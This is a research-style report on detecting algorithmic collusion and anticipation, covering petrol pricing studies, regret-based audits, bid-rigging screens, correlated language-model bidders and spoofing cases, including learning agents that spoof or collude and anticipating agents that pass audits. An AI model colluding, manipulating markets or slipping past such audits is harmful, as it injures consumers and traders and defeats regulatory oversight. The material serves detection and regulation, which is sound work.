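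A single break would have been a poor sign of adoption. When Assad and colleagues used three markers in 2021, 13,133 of the 16,027 stations had a significant break in at least one. Requiring two breaks close together is much stricter, but some breaks will still coincide by chance. If each of four markers broke once, at unrelated times spread evenly over three years, two would fall within four weeks of each other at about 27% of stations. Not every marker has a significant break at every station, which lowers that figure, but anything that bunched breaks into one season would raise it. The classification is probably informative about the stations as a group, but it would be weak evidence of adoption at any particular one.

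### What happened to margins

Comparing adopters' margins with other stations' would be misleading, because adopters were already in denser areas, faced more competition, and may have had better managers. The researchers therefore used an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but has no other influence on its margins. They chose the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted, because head offices often subsidise or support new technology and are unlikely to base a national decision on conditions at one station. In the 2021 version, each extra ten percentage points of adoption elsewhere in the brand raised a station's chance of adopting by about 6.5 points.

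The result depends heavily on this instrument. Without it, Assad and colleagues found in 2021 that adoption had a negligible effect on margins. The instrument would fail if head offices had changed their pricing policy when they introduced the software. Replacing a station's brand with a random one removed the effect, which is evidence against a nationwide trend but not against a change of policy within a brand. Assad and colleagues also used the availability of fast broadband as an instrument, since the software needs it and a brand's pricing policy doesn't control it. This gave similar but somewhat larger estimates.

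Clark and Ershov report that, using the instrument, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. Stations without local competitors gained little or nothing. In *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, a report for Sweden's competition authority, Friberg (2024) writes that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by 3.1 cents per litre, or 36%. These comparisons matter more than the average because software that simply forecast demand better or tracked wholesale costs more closely should also have helped a station with no rivals, or one whose rivals had not adopted.

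The estimated effect changed as the researchers revised their markers and definitions. Assad, Clark and colleagues put the average at 9% in both the 2020 and 2021 versions, but their estimate for two-station markets where both stations adopted rose from 28% to 38%. All three versions found the same pattern, but from fairly few markets. In the 2021 data, only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations had two adopters by the end.

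Margins in those markets started to rise about a year after both stations had adopted. Around the same time, stations became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, while their response to price increases did not change. The more expensive station in each pair also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival follows at once. But most adoptions were in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so they cover only about half a year of higher margins in a typical market.

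Friberg points out that the researchers observed neither the adoption dates nor the type of software, which may have been mostly rule-based. A programmer can write a rule such as "match any cut within five minutes" in one line. If the software followed fixed rules, the managers who adjusted them may have done the learning that took a year.

### Swedish stations with known dates

Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had better information about Sweden, where the competition authority collected details of each chain's software for a government inquiry. Three of the four large chains used rule-based algorithms. A handful of stations in one chain switched to AI pricing in 2022, and Friberg knew the exact dates. These stations began to change prices much more often and by smaller amounts, so a break test would probably have identified them. Their margins were slightly lower than those of comparable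 stations, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand.

This does not contradict the German result. The Swedish stations were few, the AI had not been running for long, and it rarely faced another AI. In Germany, too, a lone adopter did not raise margins in its market. Friberg's evidence on rule-based software is more damaging to the method. In two-station markets, stations using it responded to price cuts faster than those with manual pricing. An analyst should therefore expect a sudden drop in response time from either kind of software, whether or not it learns.

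### Amazon sellers who count on being followed

Independent sellers on Amazon often use software that adjusts their prices when a competitor's price changes. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) found that sellers who started using this software cut their prices by 17%, and market prices fell by 10%. The software's suppliers then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%.

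Suppose two sellers' programs undercut each other by $1, starting from $20 and stopping at $12. They soon reach $12 and stay there. One seller then adds a rule that resets its price to $20 every midnight. The other program, still undercutting by $1, goes up to $19, and both prices start falling again. Both sellers now earn more for part of each day. But if the second seller had fixed its price at $12, the first would lose sales every night until its price came back down.

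The second program in this example is entirely reactive, and the first only follows a clock. The person who designed the resetting rule anticipated that other programs would follow a price increase. An analyst could identify the exact day the midnight increases began and still be wrong to conclude that the software had begun to predict its rivals.

Musolff's model suggests that the average price over such a cycle will be the monopoly price, though cycles were still rare in the data. They can also be hard to detect. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles*, by Holt, Igami and Scheidegger, tested ten ways of detecting a similar pattern in petrol prices, a sharp rise followed by a series of small cuts. Most worked well on data from two Australian states, but only a few could detect the subtler cycles in Germany. Whether cycles appeared to go with higher or lower markups depended on the method.

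### Petrol retailers who learned to coordinate without algorithms

People can produce the same kind of break. In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), Byrne and de Roos studied 15 years of prices from every petrol station in Perth, Australia. BP, the largest retailer, used its prices to experiment and to send signals to rivals. Over about three years, the retailers came to raise prices every Thursday and then cut them by about two cents a day. Competition weakened and margins rose without any pricing algorithm having to learn a strategy.

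Frick notes that the German margins took about as long to rise as those in Perth, and far less time than simulated Q-learners take to reach high prices. A delay of a year or more is therefore not a sign of machine learning in particular. The comparison doesn't show that people were responsible in Germany, since commercial software may learn faster than a Q-learner.

A clear change in coordination may also have little effect on margins. Tveito (2019) studied more than 13 years of prices at Norwegian petrol stations. The largest chain led its competitors from irregular price increases to one every Monday, which had no substantial effect on margins. The second-largest chain later led them to add another increase on Thursdays. That change began a few months after the second-largest chain had grown through a merger, so an analyst who knew only the date could easily have attributed any change in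 margins to the merger, the new pricing routine or both.

### Four possible causes of a break

A break in a seller's behaviour can come from a change in the market, a software update, ordinary learning or the algorithm starting to anticipate other agents. An outsider needs a different further observation to check for each cause.

| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Change in the market | The seller's old pricing rule, given the new conditions, still predicts its prices |
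| Software update | Customers of the same supplier change on the same date in unrelated markets |
| Ordinary learning | The change follows the seller's own results, and comes sooner where prices change more often |
| Start of anticipation | The seller responds to news of what a rival will do before it has experienced any consequences |

If a rule fitted to the months before the break still predicts the seller's prices afterwards, the market has probably changed and the seller is responding as it always did. This check matters most when a rival changes first. A manager who reacts to every move by the station across the road will change prices more often once that station installs software, and may look like an adopter too. The German researchers found about 390 two-station postcodes with only one adopter, so one station's adoption did not usually make the other look like an adopter.

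Purchase records and release notes are better evidence of a software update than any statistical test, if an authority can obtain them. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol pricing software, which would also show whether local rivals use the same supplier. Without such records, simultaneous changes in pricing behaviour in towns that share only a software supplier would be strong evidence of an update.

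A system that learns from its own sales should learn faster if it changes its prices more often, because it gets more results per week, whereas an update should reach busy and quiet stations on the same day. This difference disappears if the supplier pools data from all its customers, retrains one model and sends it to everyone, because the learning then arrives as an update. Gradual learning is also hard to date, because a CUSUM score starts to climb only after the behaviour has moved further from the baseline than the allowance k, which may be long after the learning began.

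To date the start of anticipation, an outsider can look for a response such as a kettle seller ceasing to match price cuts on the afternoon its rival announces that it is closing. Price levels are a much poorer guide. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that, even among systems that learn, the effect on prices depends on consumers' search costs.

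Anticipation also overlaps with the other causes, because a supplier can add a forecasting module in an update and a system may develop something equivalent as it learns. Evidence of an update therefore does not rule out anticipation, and an analyst would still have to find out what the new version does. According to Assad and colleagues, for example, a2i's algorithm takes competitors' prices as inputs and uses a neural network to predict outcomes, probably sales or profits, but does not explicitly model what competitors will do. Such a system predicts its customers' behaviour but only reacts to its rivals, and it could still produce breaks in all four German markers.

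A system can also begin to anticipate others without a visible break in its outputs. In the hide-and-seek game, the misleader and the tracker made identical moves for ten rounds, so an observer would have seen no change if one had replaced the other in round 5. A system that already anticipated its rivals when monitoring began would show no break either, because the baseline would include that anticipation.

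A break test cannot identify the mechanism behind a change because it uses a summary of behaviour, such as the average response time. A faster data feed, a matching rule, a trained network or a manager with price alerts on a phone could cut that average from 64 minutes to 54. A forced deviation after the break could at least show whether the seller now retaliates. Britain's CMA, which is screening markets for algorithmic collusion, treats its screening tools as part of the evidence and not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis.

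## What can an audit of bids and prices establish?

If a seller was already overcharging when monitoring began, an analyst will find no break in its pricing. An auditor can still estimate the seller's *regret* by comparing what it earned with what it would have earned at other prices. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned with a better rule for choosing its actions, holding the others' actions fixed. A competitive seller should have little regret, because it takes most opportunities to gain by undercutting. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid a price war repeatedly passes up those opportunities, so its regret stays high.

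### Calibrated regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed an audit built on this idea. They treat a seller as non-collusive if its prices are close to the most profitable response to its market, including its rivals' current prices. The auditor groups the seller's past decisions by the price it charged. For each price p, the auditor finds the one replacement price q that would have earned the most in the same rounds. The average gain from all these replacements over T rounds is the seller's *calibrated regret*:

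R = (1/T) Σₚ max_q Σₜ [(q − c) xₜ(q) − (p − c) xₜ(p)]

Here c is the cost of a unit, xₜ(q) is the quantity the seller would have sold in round t at price q, and the inner sum covers only the rounds in which the seller charged p.

The example has two sellers and a stream of customers. Each customer values each seller's product at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The customer buys the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both prices exceed the products' values. Seller 1's cost per unit is 0.10 and Seller 2's is 0.20. If both compete, Seller 1 charges about 0.50 and Seller 2 charges about 0.55.

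Suppose instead that Seller 1 charges 0.60 and Seller 2 charges 0.65. The table shows what Seller 1 would sell and earn per 1,000 customers at different prices while Seller 2 stays at 0.65. The last column matters later, when the auditor does not know Seller 1's cost.

| Seller 1's price | Units sold | Profit at its true cost, 0.10 | Profit if its cost were 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 489 | 171.1 | 73.3 |
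| 0.50 | 439 | 175.5 | 87.8 |
| 0.55 | 389 | 174.9 | 97.2 |
| 0.60 | 339 | 169.4 | 101.6 |
| 0.65 | 289 | 158.8 | 101.1 |
| 0.70 | 240 | 144.0 | 96.0 |

At 0.60, Seller 1 earns 169.4 per 1,000 customers. It would have earned 175.5 at 0.50, so its regret is 6.1, or nearly 4% of its profit. Seller 2 could have gained 7.4 by charging 0.55. Yet both earn more than they would at the competitive prices, where Seller 1 would make 159.5 instead of 169.4 and Seller 2 would make 114.2 instead of 122.1. At those prices, neither could gain by changing only its own price, so both would have zero regret.

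The auditor groups decisions by price because sellers often share information for innocent reasons. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher on weekdays, so their prices rise and fall together without collusion. A simpler standard, which compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price, can miss forgone profit when sellers have such information. Suppose Seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also Seller 2's price. It earns 178.0 per 1,000 customers, slightly more than the 177.3 it could earn from the best single price, so it passes the simpler test. But it could earn 19.3 more by charging 0.52 in the rounds when it charges 0.66, and calibrated regret includes that loss.

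### What a seller must record, and what passing means

An auditor can see how much a seller sold at the price it posted, but not how much it would have sold at other prices. The seller must therefore record, for every round, the probability with which its algorithm chose each price, the price it posted and the quantity it sold. The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate the missing sales. If the algorithm charges 0.50 in only 5% of rounds, each sale at that price counts twenty times. The estimates are right on average but noisy for prices the seller rarely charges. The 2024 audit requires every price to have some chance of being chosen in every round. If a seller's algorithm does not meet this requirement, the seller can add a little random pricing, which slightly reduces its profit.

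The auditor may not know the seller's cost either. In that case, the auditor uses the cost, within a range of possible costs, that gives the seller the lowest regret. The auditor then adds a margin of error to that regret and passes the seller if the total is no more than twice a target level.

Passing therefore means that the seller came close to its most profitable prices for at least one cost in the range, which Hartline and colleagues call "plausible non-collusion". Failing means only that the record did not establish this. The seller may have colluded, but it may also have recorded too little or, as the researchers accept, priced badly without colluding. The result also applies only to the record, not to the algorithm. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes if it ends up running the competitive one.

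The audit needs a great deal of data. Suppose a market has 19 possible prices up to 0.95, each with at least a 1% chance of being chosen in every round, and the target regret is 6 per 1,000 customers. The published formula then guarantees a verdict with 95% confidence only after about 1.8 trillion rounds. An audit might work with far fewer, since this is a worst-case figure, but the requirement makes the method hard to apply to a shop that changes its prices once a day.

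### When the auditor does not know the seller's costs

Many honest sellers never use some prices, perhaps because they prefer 2.99 to 3.00. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, dropped the requirement that a seller have some chance of charging every price. If a seller has never charged some price, their auditor assumes the highest sales at that price that are consistent with the seller's record. Suppose Seller 1 has tried every price except 0.55. Demand does not rise with price, so it would have sold at most 439 units at 0.55, the number it sells at 0.50. The auditor assumes it would have sold all 439, for a profit of 197.4. Even if Seller 1 had charged 0.50, its best price, the auditor would put its regret at 21.9 instead of zero. The burden of proof is deliberately on the seller, which could clear itself by occasionally charging 0.55.

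The 2025 paper also tested what happens when the auditor knows little about costs. In 100 simulated markets of a million rounds each, two Q-learners without memory usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65, the prices in the table. Algorithms without memory cannot retaliate, so this was spurious collusion. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 12 per 1,000 customers at its true cost of 0.10, but only about 3 at an assumed cost of 0.30. An auditor with a threshold of 6 would flag the seller using the true cost but pass it using the assumed one.

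The last column of the table shows why. If a unit cost 0.30, or any amount between about 0.21 and 0.31, Seller 1's most profitable price would be 0.60. The algorithm had not been given false costs, but its high price looked like a competitive price for a seller with higher costs.

Hartline and colleagues intend the audit as what American lawyers call a per se rule, so failing it would be a violation whatever the effect on customers. But narrowing the range of costs requires investigating the particular market, which is the kind of case-by-case work a per se rule is supposed to avoid. Firms' costs also mattered in the simulations in *Detecting Algorithmic Collusion by Algorithms* (An, Xu and Zhu, 2025), where the authority was a Q-learner that decided when to investigate. When the firms' costs were fixed, the authority raised output to the competitive level however much it gained from catching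 colluders. When costs varied at random, it did so only if catching colluders was worth at least about twice the cost of an investigation.

### Two reasons for the same regret

Some sellers accept regret on purpose. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a market leader that commits to a high price because its rivals will then raise theirs. Hartline points out that such a leader cannot be distinguished from a seller that posts a high price without knowing whether it is a good one.

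The table illustrates the difficulty with the earlier example, in which a seller sets its price once a week and its rival's software immediately charges the most profitable price in reply. A seller charging p against a rival's price of r sells 1,000 × (1 − p + 0.7r) units and has no costs. The table gives the weekly seller's regret calculated in two ways. The first holds the software's price fixed, as the audit does. The second, *policy regret*, accounts for how the software would reply to each alternative price.

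| Weekly price | Software's reply | Profit | Regret with the reply held fixed | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.77 | 591.9 | 0.0 | 11.6 |
| 0.89 | 0.81 | 603.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 595.0 | 41.0 | 8.5 |

With the software's price fixed at 0.81, the seller charging 0.89 would have gained 11.2 by charging 0.78. But if it had done so, the software would have dropped its price to 0.77, and the seller would have earned 594.3, less than it earned at 0.89. The seller has regret because it chooses a price that keeps the software's price higher. The software has no regret, although it also charges more than the competitive price.

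Hartline and colleagues consider algorithms that minimise policy regret problematic for pricing because they can settle on prices that are not best responses to the rivals' current prices. In this report's terms, their audit allows first-order anticipation but not second-order anticipation. However, it does not distinguish anticipation from reaction. A seller that forecasts its rival's price and charges the best reply will pass, but so will a reactive learner that found the same price by trial and error. A seller that gives up profit now for a better response from its rival later will usually fail, as will a reactive learner that has settled on a bad price.

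Some anticipating agents would also pass. The misleader in the hide-and-seek game deliberately lost two of its eight rounds but had no calibrated regret. It scored +2 in the rounds when it searched Left and 0 when it searched Right, so switching every Left search to Right, or every Right search to Left, would not have raised its score. It used the same move to mislead the hider in some rounds and to win in others, so the move's average score did not reveal the deliberate losses. The other two seekers had no regret either.

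To tell a deliberate sacrifice from bad learning, an analyst first needs to know whether the rival responds to the seller. If the rival's price stays the same whatever the seller does, a sacrifice can't win the seller a better response, and bad learning is the likelier explanation. If the rival responds, the analyst can estimate policy regret, which takes that response into account. A seller at 1.00 has regret whether or not the analyst counts the response, which looks more like a mistake. A seller at 0.89 has regret only when the analyst ignores the response, which fits a plan, although an ignorant seller could have reached 0.89 by luck.

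As with retaliation, an announcement would reveal more. If the software's owner said that the software would keep its price at 0.81 for a month, a seller that had been holding its own price up to influence the software should drop to 0.78 at once, while a reactive learner would come down gradually, if at all. Waiting to see whether a seller's regret shrinks is less informative. Regret from ordinary learning should shrink with experience, but if a learner has stopped trying other prices, its regret can last as long as a leader's.

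### Older inferences from bids

The method for inferring a seller's cost comes from research on advertisers. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) estimated what a click was worth to companies that bid for advertising space on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It assumed only that bidders learn well enough to have little regret, meaning that no single bid used throughout would have earned them much more. Earlier methods had assumed that every bidder was already making its best response to the others. For each possible value of a click, Nekipelov and colleagues calculated the regret implied by the advertiser's bids, then chose the value that gave the least regret relative to the advertiser's earnings. They could work out what other bids would have won because they knew the auction rules and everyone's bids, but an outside auditor of a shop has no such record.

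The researchers studied nine accounts from one industry for a week, choosing accounts whose bids changed up to several times an hour and so were probably set by software. In each account, almost 30% of the listings, each an advertisement paired with a search term, fitted a value with practically no regret. Regret on the rest was spread fairly evenly up to 0.4, which means some advertisers earned 40% less than their best single bid would have earned. The researchers concluded that bidding on these listings was still in a learning phase. One listing with higher regret supports this, because its bid rose during the week as if the advertiser was experimenting.

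But regret could also come from a strategy aimed at a rival. In these auctions, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would keep its position, so the company below can raise that price by bidding more. An advertiser might overbid for a while to use up a competitor's budget. Nothing in the study suggests that these companies did so, but their regret does not rule it out.

Researchers who study bid-rigging have looked for patterns that competition cannot explain. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found one in Japanese auctions where companies compete for public contracts and the lowest bid wins. There tended to be few losing bids just above the winning bid. If a company regularly wins with a bid of 94 when the next bid is 97, it could bid 96, still win and earn 2 more. A competitive bidder might miss this opportunity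 once, but bidders that systematically bid lower than they need to are not maximising their profits. The extreme forms of the pattern are inconsistent with competition whatever the companies know about one another, and the test for this pattern still works if costs change from one auction to the next.

*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes two related tests. The first uses Japanese auctions in which companies had to bid again when every first bid exceeded a secret limit. The lowest bidder stayed lowest more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest first bids had almost tied, while the companies in second and third place swapped about half the time. The second test compares companies that barely won with companies that barely lost. Under competition, the winner of a near-tie should be close to random, so the two groups should be alike. In auctions to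 supply milk to schools around Cincinnati, where dairies colluded in the 1980s, narrow winners were much more likely than narrow losers to hold the existing contract. Elsewhere in Ohio, the two groups were about equally likely to hold it.

These tests provide stronger evidence against competition than high prices do, but they do not test for anticipation. A company that has agreed to lose only needs to bid above an agreed figure, which requires no prediction. A program following the same instruction would be purely reactive.

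An audit should also allow for competitors' errors. Hespanhol and Aswani (2020) argue in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* that tests assuming perfect equilibrium flag too many competitors as colluding. Their own test assumes that competitors are near equilibrium most of the time and occasionally far from it.

### Agents linked only through their joint behaviour

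The calibrated-regret audit examines one seller at a time. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that if each agent's own bids look exactly as they would under competition, and the agents are linked only through how their bids vary together, then any test that uses only one agent's record will flag them exactly as often as real competitors, however much data it has. This link between their bids can still reduce the auction seller's revenue.

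Regret-based audits did not separate linked agents from competitors in Xu and colleagues' simulations either, but for a different reason. Ordinary bids vary in ways that bidders' circumstances do not explain, and if that variation is noise, competitors already have some regret. The linked agents had no more regret than competitors. Xu and colleagues have not proved that this result holds in every market, and it would not hold if the unexplained variation reflected good private information.

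They also measured whether language models are linked in this way. They gave 20 models from 19 developers three prompts each and had the resulting 60 agents bid on the same orders for 200 rounds. They then removed the part of each bid that the visible features of the order could explain. The remaining parts had an average correlation of 0.053 between agents on the same model (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078), compared with 0.0001 between agents on different models.

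The correlation of 0.053 is weak, since one agent's unexplained bids account for about 0.3% of the variation in the other's. It also varied between developers and disappeared when the researchers made the models' answers more random. Many of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so current models may behave differently. Still, the contrast suggests that the link came from sharing a model rather than from a general similarity among language models.

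An auditor who compares sellers in pairs may find strong correlations even between real competitors. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain on which specialised companies bid to assemble each block of transactions. Even after the researchers removed pairs known to belong to one operator, a screen would have needed a correlation threshold of +0.81 to flag only 5% of the remaining pairs. Removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time lowered the threshold to +0.50. A longer record would not lower it further, because the correlation is not a sampling error.

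The researchers presumed the remaining pairs were honest but could not confirm it, and these bidders do not run language models. But if a market of language-model agents had similar background correlations, a correlation of 0.053 would be far too small to notice.

Prices can also be linked without either seller anticipating the other. Suppose two kettle sellers use the same language model, and it tends to suggest slightly high prices on rainy days. Their prices will tend to rise together when it rains, even if neither seller's model receives information about the other seller. An analyst who inferred coordination from this would be wrong about both sellers. The shared model is a *common cause*, and testing for it requires knowing who supplies each seller's software.

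Xu and colleagues recommend counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to distinguish conspirators from bidders with lawful connections. Some Ethereum operators legally bid under several identities. In five pairs of identities with correlations of up to 0.992, both identities belonged to the same operator. On one day, 40 bidding identities belonged to only 23 known or apparent operators. Grouping the identities by operator raised the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration, from 0.066 to 0.228. The market had fewer competitors than it seemed to have, but this does not show that anyone colluded.

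### How authorities use screens

Competition authorities use these patterns mainly to decide where to look. Chassang and Kawai write that in the United States, suspicious bidding alone often gives no grounds for legal action, partly because tacit collusion is legal. Most usable information on cartels comes from members who confess in return for leniency. A clean result can also be misleading. In one study by Kawai and Nakabayashi, companies began to pass a bid-rigging test after an intervention, although other evidence suggested that they were still colluding.

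Britain's CMA described a similar approach in March 2026. It screens for suspicious patterns using machine learning and AI agents as well as older tools, and can then investigate covertly or openly. It has extended its leniency policy to companies that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it offers up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels. It may also be able to use a market investigation to remedy coordination without establishing whether the companies reached an understanding. To prosecute, though, investigators would still need evidence that prices alone cannot provide, such as what a company knew about its software and whose data the software used.

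## How do financial supervisors infer intent from orders and trades?

Financial supervisors have a much fuller record than competition authorities. Someone monitoring a shop sees only its prices, but an exchange logs every order to buy or sell, including cancelled ones. Supervisors use these logs to look for *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders they mean to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. Spoofing is profitable only if other traders respond to the orders, so proving it comes close to proving that the trader anticipated other agents.

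### How a spoofer makes money

An exchange's order book shows how much traders are offering to buy and sell at each price. Traders often expect the price to rise when buy orders greatly outnumber sell orders, and to fall when the reverse is true. In 2011, the American futures trader Michael Coscia used two programs to exploit this. Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the opinion in which a US appeal court upheld Coscia's conviction, sets out one of the copper trades step by step:

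1. Coscia placed a small order to sell five contracts at 32755 (about $3.28 a pound), just above the market price.
2. Large buy orders followed at 32740, 32745 and 32750. They gave the impression of rising demand, and the five contracts sold.
3. Coscia then placed a small order to buy five contracts at 32750, along with orders to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765.
4. The price fell, the small order bought its five contracts, and the program immediately cancelled the large orders.

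All this took about two-thirds of a second. The gain was a twentieth of a cent per pound, or $62.50 on five standard contracts of 25,000 pounds each. Coscia repeated the process tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

This is second-order anticipation by the definitions used here, because Coscia chose the large orders for their effect on what other traders would do. But the programs themselves made no predictions and only placed and cancelled orders by fixed rules, much like the Amazon software that raised its price every midnight.

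### Intent in America, misleading signals in Europe

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors must prove that the trader had this intent when placing the order, but they need not prove that the market moved. Traders can lawfully cancel orders if circumstances change after placing them. A fill-or-kill order is cancelled automatically if it cannot be filled in full at once, but the trader wants it to be filled. Ripple distinguishes such orders from a spoofer's, which the trader never wants filled.

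The EU's Market Abuse Regulation instead prohibits orders and other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, whether or not the trader intended this. Traders can defend themselves by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Intent does matter in criminal cases, because the EU requirement that member states criminalise manipulation applies only when it is serious and intentional.

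American and European rules could give different results for software that learned to spoof by itself. An American prosecutor would have to find a person who intended to cancel the orders, and there may be none. A European supervisor could act solely on the misleading signal the orders sent.

### What the order record shows

Surveillance teams look at several measures together. The *cancellation rate* is the share of orders that a trader withdraws. *Order imbalance* is how much more a trader is offering on one side of the market than on the other. The *fill rate* is the share of orders that other traders accept, which analysts compare between buy and sell orders or between large and small ones. *Timing* covers how long an order stays in the book and how soon it disappears after the trader trades on the opposite side.

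Honest market makers, who earn money by continually offering both to buy and to sell, can look suspicious on all of these measures. Suppose one offers to buy 50 contracts at $99 and to sell 50 at $101, and a customer buys five at $101. The customer may know something the market maker doesn't, so the market maker cancels both orders within a millisecond and posts new ones at $100 and $102. The log would contain a small sale followed at once by the cancellation of a large buy order, as a spoofer's log would. If the market maker later holds more contracts than it wants, it may offer to sell far more than it offers to buy, which also creates an imbalance in its orders.

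The market maker still wants to buy, so it next posts a new, higher buy order. A spoofer who has just sold no longer needs buy orders and, like Coscia, may switch to large sell orders. A single sequence is weak evidence, but over thousands, the market maker's large orders should fill reasonably often on both sides, while the spoofer's almost never fill.

### How far the data went against Coscia

Coscia argued that because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, nothing tangible separated one trader's intentions from another's. The cancellation rate alone would have been weak evidence, but the other measures in the trial record were much more unusual.

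| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fill rate, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | Large orders: 0.08% | Coscia's small orders: 35.61% |
| Fill rate, Intercontinental Exchange | Large orders: 0.5% | Coscia's small orders: about 52% |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | Other high-frequency traders: 65% |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | Other traders: 91% to 264% |

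The difference in cancellation rates between a trader's large and small orders is the most informative of these. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders usually place orders of roughly the same size and have a single cancellation rate. Coscia was the only trader the exchange examined in that period who had a low cancellation rate for small orders and a very high one for large orders.

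These figures show that Coscia could not have expected the large orders to fill, but expecting an order not to fill is different from intending to cancel it. A trader might leave a large buy order well below the market price in case of a sudden drop. The order would rarely fill, but the trader would be pleased if it did. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to look at what the trader does when a fill becomes likely.

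Jeremiah Park, who wrote the programs, testified that they cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or when the small orders had filled completely, or when a large order had started to fill. Someone who wanted to trade would have little reason to cancel an order because it had started to fill, although a market maker might do so because a partial fill suggests that the price is about to move. Park also said that Coscia had asked for something that worked "like a decoy", which Park took to mean getting "a reaction from the other algorithms".

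An analyst with precise timestamps could probably have worked out the three cancellation rules without Park, but not the reason for them. Coscia himself had said that lopsided markets, with a larger order on one side, seemed to produce more trading. That is a prediction about other traders, so he had in effect admitted to anticipating them. The dispute was over whether the large orders were genuine, which is a separate question because a trader can predict how others will react to an order and still want it to fill.

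The court held that no single piece of circumstantial evidence necessarily establishes spoofing, but that a reasonable jury could convict on all of it together. White, Preiserowicz and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* that the decision may not mean statistics alone can support a criminal conviction, because the court also relied on evidence other than the trading figures. Prosecutors also had witnesses in the later trial of three former JPMorgan precious-metals traders. Co-workers testified that the defendants had taught them to spoof and became angry when other traders accepted spoof orders before the defendants could cancel them (Quinn Emanuel, *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*).

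### Software that learns to spoof

If nobody designed a decoy, no one like Park can explain its purpose. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, describes how such a decoy could arise. An algorithm tasked with selling may discover by trial and error that placing buy orders first leads other traders to buy and improves the price it gets. It does not assess whether the orders mislead anyone.

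Takanobu Mizuta reported in 2020 that a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies its most profitable strategies, found market manipulation to be the best strategy in an artificial market, although its builder had not intended this. In 2022, David Byrd reported that a simulated trading agent rewarded only for profit learned to spoof on its own. When Byrd added a spoofing detector to the reward, the agent avoided spoofing and still made a profit, but a smaller one.

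A learning agent can spoof without predicting anything. A Q-learner would only have to find that placing a large buy order and then cancelling it tends to precede profitable sales. It would be reactive by the definitions used here, even though its strategy works only because of how other traders respond. Spoofing is therefore good evidence of anticipation when a person designed the strategy, but much weaker evidence when an algorithm learned it.

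A supervisor with access to the software could test what the large orders are for by running it in a simulated market where other traders ignore the order book. If the orders are decoys, they should no longer be worthwhile there. If the algorithm received information about the change and stopped placing them at once, that would suggest it predicts other traders' reactions, as in the pricing tests.

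### Trading like a cartel without an agreement

Spoofing leaves a record of cancelled orders, but algorithms can also gain at other traders' expense by trading less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market where a new asset trades each period. A few speculators know what the asset is worth, while "noise traders" buy or sell at random. A market maker sees only the combined orders of these two groups and sets the price. "Information-insensitive" investors buy when the price is low and sell when it is high, without following news about the asset.

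Suppose an asset is worth $1 more than its usual price, and every 1,000 units speculators buy raises the price by $1. Ignoring noise, two speculators would earn the following amounts.

| Situation | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 | 333 | $0.67 | $111 | $111 |
| Both act as a cartel | 250 | 250 | $0.50 | $125 | $125 |
| A cheats on the cartel | 375 | 250 | $0.63 | $141 | $94 |

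Each speculator's purchases make the asset more expensive for both. Together they earn the most by holding back, but each can gain in the short run by buying more. Sellers who keep their prices high face the same temptation.

The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learners whose states were the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the algorithms got about three-quarters of the way from competitive to cartel profits, earning around 10% more than they would have by competing. They did this with a *price trigger*, trading cautiously as long as the price stayed close to what cautious trading would produce. If it moved too far, they traded aggressively in the next period, and both lost money.

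Dou and colleagues confirmed this by forcing one algorithm to trade too much for a single period. Both algorithms traded aggressively in the next period and much less aggressively in the one after. The researchers also moved the price with unexpected noise orders. An order equal to 0.25% of an algorithm's typical trade produced no response on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% produced responses of about the same size, as expected from a trigger. When the researchers removed the last price from what the algorithms could see, the extra profit disappeared.

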